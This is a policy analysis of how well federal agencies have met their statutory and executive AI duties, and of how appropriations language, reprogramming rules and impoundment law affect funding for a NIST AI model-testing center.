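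The defense authorization bill was at risk. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total defense spending and military action against Iran. Sen. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected the authorization and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time," according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Current funding runs out on December 11, and leaders were discussing a stopgap into late March. A stopgap would keep the government open, but the authorization bill would still expire on January 3 with all other pending bills. If negotiators miss that date, the new Democratic majorities will write the next version, and supporters of a stronger mandate for the Center would have a better chance of including it.

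## How often agencies have carried out the AI duties Congress gave them

Since 2019, federal agencies have had legal duties concerning AI, mostly to write plans, guidance and lists. They failed to meet many of these duties, even under presidents who wanted the work done. So a missed deadline under a law like H.R. 9363 wouldn't by itself prove that the official responsible was resisting.

### The Stanford count

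The most detailed check of whether agencies carried out their AI duties dates from late 2022. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, and two executive orders on AI that President Trump issued in 2019 and 2020. They listed every instruction to an agency, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider," and excluded one that was not yet due, which left 45 duties. Only six of these came from Congress. The rest came from the executive orders, which also bind agencies.

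The researchers then searched public documents for signs of compliance, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt. They counted a duty with a deadline as implemented if the agency had done the work, even late, and could count it as not implemented if nothing public showed that the work existed. For a duty without a deadline, they wanted strong public evidence either way. If the agency didn't have to announce its work and the records were inconclusive, they marked the duty as unknown.

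By this standard, agencies had implemented 12 of the 45 duties (27 percent) and failed to implement seven. The status of the other 26 was unknown. The paper's main text gives the number implemented as 11 and its abstract gives the share as "fewer than 40 percent," but its detailed tables add up to 12. If agencies had implemented all 26 of the unknown duties, the rate would be 84 percent. So the study is better evidence of what outsiders could verify than of what agencies did. Congressional committees can ask for unpublished records if someone thinks to do so.

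Regrouping the study's results suggests that deadlines helped less than a drafter might hope.

| Type of duty | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a deadline (26) | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Without a deadline (19) | 5 | 14 | 0 |

Agencies met almost the same share of duties with deadlines as of duties without them, but every confirmed failure involved a deadline. That is partly due to the counting rules, since it is hard to confirm that an agency failed to "consider" something. Agencies did somewhat better on duties with deadlines than on the rest under the two executive orders, but worse under the act, where they met none of the four deadlines.

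Agencies had clearly met only one duty in the act, which was to set up an AI Center of Excellence in the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, dates that center to fall 2019. The act passed more than a year later, so the agency complied by keeping an office it already had.

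Two offices were responsible for all four missed deadlines. The Office of Personnel Management owed Congress a plan for a new category of AI jobs by May 2021. It then had until July 2022 to create the category and estimate how many AI workers each agency needed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, had to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021. Agencies had until April 2022 to post plans for following that guidance, but they couldn't because OMB had not issued it. H.R. 9363 has a similar weakness, since the director's duty to evaluate covered systems depends on NIST defining them first.

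### Plans and inventories

The 2019 executive order required agencies that regulate AI to write plans for doing so, and the budget office told them to post the plans by May 2021. Lawrence and her colleagues found that only five of the 41 agencies they thought the order covered had done so by November 2022. Those five include the Department of Energy, which wrote "None" in every section of its plan, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which listed four planned actions and 11 statutes that let it regulate AI. The government had never said which agencies had to write a plan, and when the researchers asked a member of the committee responsible, they got no answer.

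The 2020 order required agencies to publish yearly inventories of the AI they used. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies, 168 had no published uses. Some may have used no AI, and the order didn't specify whether they had to report that. A fairer test is the 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using machine learning, 23 of which had published nothing.

Agency size seems to have mattered. Among agencies with more than 400 employees, 47 of 125 had published an inventory or appeared in their parent department's, compared with 5 of the 95 smaller ones. Smaller agencies are less likely to have anything to list, so staffing may explain only part of the gap.

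### What Congress's auditor has found since

Congress wrote the inventory duty into law with the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022. A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five gave complete information. Of the 23, 10 had met every agency-level duty that GAO tested, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. These results look better than Stanford's, but the two are hard to compare because GAO chose large agencies, tested fewer duties, and could question officials directly.

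GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for closing the gaps. By July 2025, agencies had implemented four. One of the four was that the budget office publish a schedule for its AI guidance. GAO counted it as implemented because President Biden's October 2023 executive order contained such a schedule, and still counted it in July 2025, although President Trump had revoked the order that January.

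In its 2025 report, GAO listed 94 current government-wide AI requirements in laws, executive orders and guidance. It did not assess whether agencies complied, so the list can't be used to update the Stanford figure. The budget office, which had 15 of the requirements, declined to meet the auditors and did not respond to their request for comments on the draft. GAO addressed the report to five members of Congress. Two of them, Brian Babin and Jay Obernolte, took H.R. 9363 through committee nine months later.

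GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published its inventory. The agency published nothing for 2021 through 2024 and released its first public inventory, with seven uses, in March 2026, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop reports that the agency showed GAO an internal list for 2024 with 21 uses, all of which it had shut down, paused or never deployed by March 2025. Officials said the pause gave them time to check the uses against new executive orders. The agency's chief information officer had also changed several times. The failure to publish sounds more like disorganization than a deliberate refusal.

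Publication has improved overall. Digital Government Hub (2026), summarizing a Brookings Institution study, reports over 3,600 published uses across 41 agencies, a fivefold increase between 2023 and 2025. Part of that increase must come from agencies using more AI, so it doesn't measure compliance.

The budget office has been slow to act on GAO's advice on other subjects too. In August 2024 GAO named 37 recommendations to the office as priorities, and two years later the office had implemented 11, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). GAO closed another eight as no longer valid, so the number of open recommendations can fall even when an agency doesn't implement them.

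### Four duties compared

The clearest success is NIST's AI risk management framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required it, and NIST published it in January 2023, roughly on Congress's two-year schedule. NIST routinely writes voluntary guides. It had also delivered a plan for AI standards in August 2019, as Trump's first AI order required. But NIST reported no AI uses in its own inventory, which Lawrence and colleagues call questionable, although the order requiring the inventory exempted research.

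The budget office was much slower to issue the guidance that the AI in Government Act required, releasing it on March 28, 2024, about two and a half years late. GAO found that the office had met most of the duty but had not given agencies the required template for their plans. GAO's count of implemented recommendations suggests that this was still unresolved in July 2025.

The guidance came five months after Biden's executive order set its own deadlines for the budget office. When Trump ordered a revision in January 2025, the office finished it in ten weeks. The office does seem to work faster for the president than for Congress, but revising a document is easier than writing one, and the office had also been about 16 months late with the guidance on regulating AI that Trump's 2019 order required. The act requires further updates every two years until 2037, with the next due by April 3, 2027.

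The National AI Advisory Committee shows how a body can exist in law and do very little. The 2020 initiative act created it to advise the president, and the secretary of commerce appoints its members. The committee met on January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump took office, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop reports that the meeting was public and virtual, and that members voted for a list of ten AI priorities to send him. By July 2025, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* web page listed no scheduled meetings. In February 2026 the committee was reported to have held no public meeting since the change of administration. That omits the January meeting, but if the report is otherwise right, the committee went at least a year without meeting in public. Whether it has met since then is unclear.

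GAO's 2025 report still lists the committee among ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. A framework stays published once it is finished, but a committee needs someone to keep appointing members and calling meetings. Testing AI models is also ongoing work, so the committee's record is the more worrying precedent for the Center. Ongoing duties are also hard to monitor from outside. The Stanford researchers could confirm compliance with only four of 15 such duties and marked the other 11 as unknown.

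The defense authorization for fiscal 2026 created a duty much closer to the Center's work. It required the Defense Department to set up a team to assess AI models, separate from the steering committee on advanced AI that the same law created. Because it is unclear whether the department has done so, the team belongs in the unknown group for now rather than among the missed duties.

### Why some duties were met

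Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of capacity, made worse by vague instructions. Agencies lacked technical staff and committed leaders, and less than 2 percent of new American PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020. This explanation fits the poor results of small agencies and the fact that hardly anyone opposed an inventory or a job category. But the study doesn't record how much money came with each duty, so it can't show whether better funding would have helped.

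A willing office probably matters more than a deadline. Both NIST and the budget office had a deadline, but only NIST's task resembled its normal work. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offers a rough comparison, because the White House wanted its 103 recommendations carried out. A majority had made publicly verifiable progress by August 27, 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), though few can have been backed by a statute. "Progress" is a lower bar than the Stanford study's "implemented," so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

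Outside checking appears to help a little. After the Stanford researchers released their first findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation for not having one. The researchers say their work may have prompted some of these postings. The Small Business Administration was one of the eight, though it presumably posted only an explanation, since GAO says it published no inventory in those years. The agency released its first real inventory two months before GAO's report on it came out, quite possibly because auditors were asking. GAO can embarrass an agency and inform Congress, but it can't make anyone follow its recommendations. It also depends on officials being willing to talk to it, and the budget office would not do so in 2025.

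Four cases, one of them unresolved, are too few to separate these explanations. NIST had expertise, interest and a deadline, and any one of them might have been enough. It is also easy to call an office willing once it has delivered. The 45 Stanford duties are a smaller sample than they appear, because a single late document could put dozens of agencies in breach.

These duties were also easier than the one Congress would give the Center. They mostly concerned plans, guidance, data and hiring, and complying usually meant some extra work at worst. Officials would have more reason to stall if they had to test a powerful company's model and report a bad result, so compliance under a hostile president would probably be worse than in the Stanford figures.

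## What an appropriation obliges an agency to do

The Stanford researchers couldn't say how much money came with the duties they counted. Congress has its most direct control over money, because officials can't lawfully spend any that it hasn't appropriated. Members of Congress say they gave the Center $10 million for fiscal 2026, but that figure comes from a companion document that isn't law. The paragraphs that fund NIST in that year's act, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), mention neither the Center nor AI.

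### From Congress to a signed contract

Congress normally authorizes a program before appropriating money for it, but the Center has no authorization of its own, so NIST funds it under the agency's general powers. The $20 million a year that H.R. 9363 would authorize wouldn't bind appropriators. They could legally provide more, because a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier one. House rules, however, let members object to spending above an authorized sum.

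Congress appropriates money to accounts, and the Center's money is in NIST's account for scientific and technical research, which received $1,249,239,000 for fiscal 2026. About $405 million of that is for earmarks, which are outside projects that members of Congress chose. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts the remainder at $843.9 million, $13.25 million less than the year before. This money has to cover all of NIST's laboratory research, from cybersecurity to communications networks. NIST's total budget rose by $690 million in the same act, but earmarks made up $663 million of the increase.

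The appropriations committees set out in the explanatory statement how they expect the agency to divide the lump sum. NIST then writes a spending plan. The 2026 agreement gave agencies 45 days from enactment to produce one, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. President Trump signed the act in January, so the plan was due by mid-March at the latest. On March 27, Gates and Szakal still listed it as "under Executive Branch review." The delay may have been routine, but such a review lets the commerce secretary and the White House budget office change how the money is divided before Congress sees the plan.

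Even with a finished plan, NIST commits money only when it takes on an obligation, such as by signing a contract, and it can change its plans until then. If the Center signs a $600,000 contract for cloud servers in May, it obligates $600,000 that day, although it may pay the bills over the following year.

### A floor for AI research and a ceiling for the Center

In the explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, the committees provided "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through the Center. The $10 million appears to be part of the $55 million.

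The first phrase sets a floor, so NIST would fall short by spending $54 million on AI research but could spend $80 million. The second sets a ceiling, so NIST could spend $10 million on the Center, $3 million, or nothing. The committees' drafters know the difference. In the statement, which the Senate Appropriations Committee posted, a single sentence on export promotion provides "up to" $1 million for rural export centers and "not less than" $1 million for a national one.

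Legislators have sensible reasons to write "up to." A young office may not be able to hire fast enough to use its full budget, and a floor would encourage it to buy things it doesn't need. A ceiling also keeps an ambitious director from absorbing the rest of NIST's AI money. But a ceiling doesn't protect the office from neglect, which is what the Center's supporters were worried about in 2026.

### Which words are law

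The floor is also weaker than it sounds because members voted only on the bill, not on the statement, and the president signed only the bill. The House had agreed to let the chairman of its Appropriations Committee insert into the Congressional Record "such material as he may deem explanatory." The House Rules Committee Democrats' page *H.R. 6938* (2026) shows that the committees revised the part of the statement covering Commerce on January 7, the day before the House passed the bill.

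Section 4 of the act says that the statement "shall have the same effect" on the allocation of funds as one from a conference committee, where the two chambers settle their differences over a bill. A conference committee's statement is guidance, not law, so section 4 doesn't turn this statement into law either.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had run a program that treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congress funded the Service with a lump sum and never named the program in an appropriations act, though committees had mentioned it in their reports. In 1985 the Service ended the treatment and reassigned the staff to a planned national program, and the children's families sued. The justices ruled unanimously that courts could not review how the agency had divided its lump sum, since the purpose of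 a lump sum is to let an agency adapt. They agreed with GAO that committee reports do not legally bind an agency, but warned that an agency that ignores Congress's expectations may face "grave political consequences."

GAO had reached its view in a 1975 dispute over a fighter plane. A conference committee had written in its report that the Navy's new fighter should be adapted from the F-16, which the Air Force had selected. The Navy instead chose the design that became the F/A-18, and LTV Aerospace, which had hoped to build the Navy's version of the F-16, protested. GAO found that the Navy had broken no law, because Congress had not put the committee's condition in the act.

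The Center is in much the same position as the children's program, except that the committees gave it a dollar figure. If NIST spent less than $55 million on AI research, or nothing on the Center, it would go against the committees' wishes but would not violate the appropriations act.

Congress can make figures in a statement binding by adopting them in the act, a method GAO accepted in a 2008 decision. The 2026 act does this for NIST's earmarks. NIST must spend the $405 million on the projects "and in the amounts" listed in a table in the statement, and it may not transfer the money to any other purpose. So a member's project at a local university can have firmer legal protection than the Center, even within the same NIST account.

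The act gives even broader protection to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather and oceans agency. About $4.86 billion of its money "shall be for the purposes and in the amounts specified" in the statement's tables. Rep. Grace Meng, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that wrote the Commerce part of the act, said the act would make agencies spend money "as Congress intended rather than for their own political purposes." Her description fits the NOAA paragraph but not NIST's laboratory money.

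The stronger wording may not last. For fiscal 2027, the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would require NOAA only to follow reprogramming procedures if it departed from the committee's figures for specific activities. Reprogramming means moving money from one activity to another within an account.

### Asking the committees first

Appropriations committees have long wanted a veto over reprogramming. Federal Budget IQ quotes a rule in the 2026 agreement that programs listed in the committees' text "shall not be subject to reductions or reprogramming without prior approval of the Committees."

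The Supreme Court took away the legal force of clauses that require a committee to approve an agency's spending in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, and the House of Representatives reversed their decision by its own vote, as a statute then allowed. The Court struck down this power because Congress can change people's legal rights or duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. A committee is only part of one chamber, so it can't have a legal veto over how an agency spends its money. Congress may still require an agency to notify a committee and wait before acting, and presidents since then have generally read approval clauses as requests for notice.

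Section 505 of these acts, the reprogramming clause, has usually required 15 days' notice. In its report on the 2027 bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the House Appropriations Committee expects a letter at least 30 days ahead. Changes that need a letter include creating or eliminating a program, reorganizing or renaming an office, and cutting an activity's funds or staff by 5 percent. A rule like this would cover the Center's change of name in autumn 2026, but one letter would satisfy the rule.

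Agencies often do what the committees want anyway, because they will need money again next year. In 1984 President Reagan objected to a clause that made NASA get committee approval before it exceeded certain spending limits. The House committee responded by proposing to remove both the clause and NASA's power to exceed the limits. NASA's administrator, James Beggs, then wrote to the committees and offered to keep seeking their approval informally, which NASA had no legal duty to do, because it preferred this to losing the flexibility.

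The House committee made the same threat in its 2027 report. It described reprogramming as a matter of "comity," or mutual respect, and warned that if comity fails it may write detailed limits into law, so that programs "become absolutes" that only new legislation can change. This is a serious threat to an agency that values its freedom to move money around. It might work less well on a commerce secretary who wants a weaker Center, because much of the harm would fall on NIST's laboratories. The committee would have to decide whether protecting a $10 million office was worth restricting the other $834 million.

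### Bans on spending

Congress has more success forbidding agencies to spend money than requiring them to spend it. A typical ban begins "none of the funds made available by this Act may be used" and then names the forbidden activity. The Antideficiency Act prohibits officials from spending money that Congress hasn't provided, and GAO treats spending that defies such a ban as a violation of the act. An official who violates it can lose pay or be fired. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, though prosecutors have rarely, if ever, used that provision.

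Proving that an agency has broken a ban is fairly easy. In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from using their funds for bilateral dealings with China. The science office took part in talks with Chinese officials that May, and GAO found that it had broken the law by spending about $3,500. The auditors only had to show that the office had made a forbidden payment. An order to test AI models well would be much harder to audit, because auditors would have to decide how many tests were enough and whether the testers had chosen the right ones, and the agency would probably know more about both than they did.

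The 2011 case also shows how a president can resist a ban. The Justice Department had advised the science office that the ban was unconstitutional when it interfered with diplomacy, so the office went ahead despite the ban. Nobody appears to have been punished. A ban on a technical activity at NIST would be harder to challenge on those grounds, because the president has no comparable constitutional claim to run a standards laboratory without interference.

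A legislature can also press an agency to perform a duty by banning some of its spending until it does. In the defense authorization for fiscal 2026, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over unedited video of its strikes on boats. Appropriators could similarly withhold part of the commerce secretary's office budget until the committees have received the Center's assessments for the year. The secretary could still send thin reports, but he would lose money he wants if he sent none.

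### The manufacturing centers

NIST also runs the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. The administration asked Congress to give the network no money for fiscal 2026. Congress instead wrote in the act itself that $175 million "shall be for" the partnership, so NIST can't lawfully use that money for anything else.

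The explanatory statement also bars NIST from reducing the number of active centers and requires that at least 85 percent of the money go to them. Mark Skinner, who covered the agreement for the nonprofit SSTI, reports that it also keeps the terms and conditions of fiscal 2024.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told ten centers, including those in Maine, Iowa and Wyoming, that it would not renew their funding agreements. Members of both parties objected, and within weeks the department extended the funding to the end of the fiscal year. The ban on reducing the number of centers looks like a response, since it forbids what the department had tried to do. Congress had already used the "shall be for" wording in the act for fiscal 2024, before this dispute.

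The Senate Appropriations Committee had proposed bill language requiring the program to keep centers in all 50 states and Puerto Rico, but the paragraph that funds the program in the final act has no such requirement. The explanatory statement includes a similar protection, but it isn't binding, so NIST could lawfully let one center close and give its share to the others. The centers' supporters evidently didn't think a statement was enough. For fiscal 2027, they asked Senate appropriators for bill language that would make NIST renew the centers' agreements promptly and pass on 85 percent of the money.

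The manufacturing program's advantage over the Center is mostly political. The program has clients in every state who complain to their members of Congress when its funding stops. The Center works mainly with a handful of large companies, and few voters would notice if it closed.

### The Center's money, 2024 to 2027

The Center's funding is small and has hardly changed, although the models it tests have become much more capable. The table also gives NIST's laboratory research budget, excluding earmarks, because the Center is funded from it.

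| Fiscal year | Money for the Center | Source of the figure | NIST laboratory research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $10 million, plus a loan of about $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund | Explanatory statement; the fund's own award | $857.2 million |
| 2025 | No new figure; the 2024 level continued | Full-year stopgap law | $857.2 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement | $843.9 million |
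| 2027 | No full-year figure yet | Stopgap law until December 11, 2026 | $725.4 million in the House bill |
| 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | H.R. 9363, not enacted | – |
| 2027–2032 | $100 million a year | Rep. Jay Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 | – |

The loan shouldn't count as a lasting increase in NIST's funding. The Technology Modernization Fund normally expects agencies to repay at least part of what they receive, and NIST would have to make that repayment from a later budget.

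A figure in an explanatory statement can be fragile, as fiscal 2025 shows. Congress passed a single law that kept most accounts in the Commerce bill at their 2024 levels, instead of passing a regular Commerce appropriation (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The law set totals for accounts and came with no new explanatory statement, so the Center's $10 million for 2025 was an inference from the year before.

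For fiscal 2027, the House bill would give NIST's research account $1 billion, but about $275 million of that is for earmarks, which leaves 14 percent less for laboratory research than in 2026. The bill's NIST paragraphs again contain nothing on AI, so any figure for the Center would have to come from committee text. The Senate committee's bill is about $3.7 billion larger overall than the House's. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for AI research at NIST and two other agencies. The two chambers would still have to agree on a figure for the Center, which could easily lose funding if NIST's research budget shrank as much as the House proposed.

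At the start of December 2026, NIST was apparently operating under the stopgap that ends on December 11. A stopgap normally continues funding at the previous year's rate. If NIST gave the Center the full $10 million rate, the Center would receive about $2 million for the 72 days from October 1. Unspent money from earlier years would also be available, because NIST's research appropriation does not expire.

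### What Commerce could do with $10 million

Suppose the commerce secretary wants a smaller Center and tells NIST to give it $2 million of the 2026 money. That might pay for eight experts, with little left for computing. NIST spends the other $8 million measuring the accuracy of facial recognition software, which also counts as AI research.

This would be lawful. The act provides money for NIST's necessary expenses, and NIST has spent all $10 million on them. It has also followed the explanatory statement exactly, because AI research still gets its $55 million and the Center has stayed within its ceiling.

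The committees could object that they were never told. If the Center counts as a separate activity, an 80 percent cut is far above the 5 percent threshold for a letter. But the NIST budget that Gates and Szakal presented has no separate line for the Center. The secretary could argue that he had only moved money within laboratory research, where $8 million is less than 1 percent of the total. Even if he lost that argument, he could send the letter, wait and then make the cut.

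He could even give the Center nothing, after notifying the committees that he was eliminating a program. Or he could give it the full $10 million and have it write voluntary standards all year without testing any models. H.R. 9363 would rule out closing the Center, but giving it only $2 million would probably still be lawful, because the bill sets no minimum budget.

He couldn't move the $10 million to another agency's account, such as that of the president's Super Intelligence Force, unless a statute permitted it, though NIST may pay other agencies for services it needs. Leaving the $8 million unspent would be withholding, which has its own legal rules, and he couldn't do it just because he disliked the program.

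A secretary who supported the Center could use the same freedom to expand it. The $10 million ceiling is in the statement, so NIST could notify the committees and spend $15 million. When Michael Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that the Center could use more resources, the administration could have taken some of them from NIST's existing budget without a new law.

Congress could prevent the Center from being funded at only $2 million by adding one clause to the act, providing that "not less than $10,000,000 shall be for" model evaluations by the Center. NIST would lose some flexibility, and money might go unspent if the Center couldn't hire enough testers. The secretary could still spend the whole sum on testing Chinese models.

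## When the executive does not spend the money

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits when a president and his officials may hold back money that Congress has appropriated, including the Center's. Congress passed it after President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars on programs he opposed.

### How the act works

GAO's web page *Impoundment Control Act* defines an impoundment as any action or inaction by executive officials that delays or withholds enacted funding. The act permits two kinds, deferrals and rescissions, and the president must report both to Congress in a "special message."

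A deferral is a temporary delay that can't run past the end of the fiscal year on September 30. The president may defer money only to provide for contingencies, to make savings when requirements change or work becomes more efficient, or where another law specifically allows it. Disagreement with a program is not a permitted reason. The act originally gave presidents more room but let either chamber of Congress overturn a deferral by its own vote. *Chadha* made such votes invalid. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the deferral power was invalid without them, and Congress then limited it to the three reasons above.

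A rescission cancels the money permanently, and only Congress can enact one. The president may propose one for any reason, including policy, and may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. The count leaves out adjournments of more than three days, so the hold can last longer than 45 calendar days. Congress considers a bill to approve the request under faster procedures than usual, and senators can't filibuster it. If Congress doesn't pass a bill in time, the administration must release the money and may not propose to cancel it again.

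Trump used this procedure in 2025. In May he asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion, and the White House budget office froze the money. In July Congress canceled $9 billion of it. This was the first time since 1992 that a president had won a rescission bill under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

The comptroller general, who heads GAO, reviews each special message. If officials withhold money without sending one, the comptroller general must report that to Congress and may also sue. The report doesn't release any money by itself.

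### Lawful and unlawful delay

Agencies often spend money late for ordinary reasons. GAO calls this a programmatic delay, and it is lawful if the agency is taking the steps required before it can spend. CREW's *Key ICA Concepts* (2025), a watchdog group's guide, gives the example of a federal housing grant program. The housing department had to write regulations before it could award grants, so the president didn't need to report the delay as a deferral. In 2021 GAO also accepted the Biden administration's pause in building the border wall because environmental reviews were under way, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget advocacy group.

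GAO reached the opposite conclusion about military aid to Ukraine. In the summer of 2019, the budget office withheld about $214 million that Congress had given the Pentagon for that aid. GAO found that the delay was not programmatic and that the office had acted for a policy reason, which the act doesn't allow.

Whether a delay is lawful depends on its reason, not its length. If the Center couldn't spend its money because new testers were waiting for security clearances, the delay would be programmatic and lawful. Under H.R. 9363, NIST could also lawfully wait to pay for tests of covered AI systems until it had defined which systems were covered, as long as someone was actually writing the definition. The same delay would be unlawful if the secretary had told NIST to write slowly, but outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart.

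### Apportionment and slow hiring

Before an agency can spend its appropriation, the budget office divides the money by quarter or by project, a step called apportionment. Officials may not commit more than the office has released. This keeps agencies from running out of money before the year ends, but the budget office can also attach conditions to the money or release it late. It withheld the Ukraine aid by adding footnotes to nine apportionment schedules, which made the remaining money unavailable.

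Releasing money late can do nearly as much damage as refusing to release it. If the budget office gave the Center $10 million at the start of September, the Center would have four weeks to recruit staff and sign contracts. *Science* reported in March 2026 that the budget office was using apportionment to slow research money at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, according to the newsletter fedbudgetguy (2026). The law requires the office to publish its apportionments, which would help Congress spot such delays, but in January 2026 a federal district court found that the office was violating that requirement.

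Slow hiring can leave money unspent without any order to withhold it. Suppose the Center plans to hire ten experts in October at annual salaries of $250,000. If they start the following July instead, nine months of pay, or about $1.9 million, goes unspent. The delay might come from a hiring freeze, a slow personnel office or candidates who prefer a job at Anthropic. GAO's definition of impoundment includes inaction, so a deliberate delay in hiring could count, but GAO would need evidence of the motive.

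The closest precedent is the health department's 2025 freeze on its agencies' communications. The agencies stopped publishing notices of the meetings that review grant applications, and NIH awarded fewer grants as a result. Axios (2025) reported that GAO counted the freeze among several actions by which the department had unlawfully withheld money. So an administration can violate the act by blocking a routine step, even if it takes no direct action on the money. NIH awards thousands of grants a year, so a sudden drop is easy to see. A similar slowdown would be harder to see at the Center, which has a small staff and no regular output to compare.

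### Must a president spend the money?

The act assumes that a president must spend what Congress appropriates unless a law lets him withhold it. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, and other advocates of presidential power reject that assumption and argue that an appropriation sets only a maximum. The Constitution forbids officials to draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation, but it doesn't expressly tell the president to draw all of it. In their view, judging how much a program needs is part of executing the law, and a president who can achieve Congress's aim for less shouldn't have to spend the rest. They point to Thomas Jefferson, who told Congress in 1803 that he hadn't spent $50,000 meant for gunboats because tensions on the Mississippi had eased.

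Defenders of Congress reply that a president who objects to spending can veto the bill. Congress can override a veto, but it has nothing to override if he signs the bill and then ignores the parts he dislikes. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let presidents cancel individual items, and GAO sees the same constitutional problem when a president lets appropriated money expire. Jefferson's example is also weaker than it looks, because the 1803 act allowed him to build up to 15 boats but did not require him to build any.

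The Supreme Court decided its best-known impoundment case, *Train v. City of New York* (1975), on the wording of a statute. In 1972 Congress overrode Nixon's veto of a water pollution law that authorized up to $11 billion over two years for grants to build sewage plants. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency to allot only $5 billion. The law provided that the authorized sums "shall be allotted," and the justices ruled that the agency's head, Russell Train, had no power to allot less, even though the words "not to exceed" preceded the dollar amounts. The Court didn't decide whether a president has a constitutional power to impound.

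Lower courts consistently rejected the idea that the Constitution let President Nixon withhold money Congress had appropriated. Justice Elena Kagan recounted this history in her dissent in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), a Supreme Court case about foreign aid. States, organizations and individuals brought more than 60 suits against Nixon's impoundments. In each case, the courts still had to decide whether the particular law required the spending or left the president a choice.

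That seems the right question for the Center too. The claim that an appropriation is only a maximum is weak when a law orders an agency to spend a stated sum. It is more plausible for a lump sum that covers an agency's "necessary expenses," like NIST's, because the agency may meet its needs for less. The committees' "up to" $10 million for the Center is even less like the command in *Train*.

Better wording might not make this administration spend the money. Congress's early 2026 spending package put dozens of limits on how the executive handles money. Rachel Cauley, the budget office's communications director, told the New York Times that the package had compromised "none of our executive authorities to control spending," as quoted by fedbudgetguy.

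### The pocket rescission of August 2025

Many appropriations expire, usually on September 30, and an agency can't make new commitments with them after that. In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel money that has fewer than 45 days left, then withholds it until it expires. Normally the president has to release the money if Congress does nothing, but in this case the program loses it.

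On August 28, 2025, Trump proposed to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that was due to expire about a month later. The White House said it would withhold the money until it expired unless Congress canceled it first. This was the first use of the tactic, called a pocket rescission, in nearly 50 years, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News.

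GAO had already rejected this tactic during Trump's first term, in a decision written for the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Budget Committee. GAO (2018) concluded that officials must release the money early enough for the agency to commit it sensibly before it expires, even if the 45 days aren't over. It relied mainly on the act's text, under which money proposed for rescission "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress cancels it. Withholding the money until it expires would break that requirement because expired money can't be obligated.

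The budget office relies on a different part of the act, which expressly bars deferrals from running into the next fiscal year but sets no such limit for rescission requests. The office infers that Congress considered the end of the year and chose to restrict only deferrals. GAO's reading fits the act better overall, though the budget office's argument about drafting is reasonable. The act makes cancellation depend on Congress passing a bill, and the budget office's reading would let a president avoid that by making the request late enough in the fiscal year.

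Vought has accused GAO of being "hyper partisan" and of changing its position depending on which party holds the White House. GAO acknowledges that its position has "evolved over time" and attributes this to new Supreme Court cases and amendments to the act. But it adopted its current position under a Republican president and has kept it since.

A federal district judge agreed that the withholding was unlawful and went further than GAO. He appeared to conclude that the administration couldn't withhold the money even during the 45 days, although presidents of both parties had done so. On September 3 he ordered the administration to commit about $10.5 billion in expiring aid, including $4 billion from the August request. The case did not cover the request's other $900 million, which was for the United Nations and other international organizations (Roll Call, 2025).

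On September 26 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the $4 billion while the case continued. The majority's preliminary view was that the aid groups probably couldn't bring this kind of suit, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs outweighed the harm to the groups. The Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful, and it warned against reading the order as a final ruling. But the money was due to expire four days later, and Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, objected that it would now never reach the people Congress meant it for.

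### From foreign aid to domestic programs

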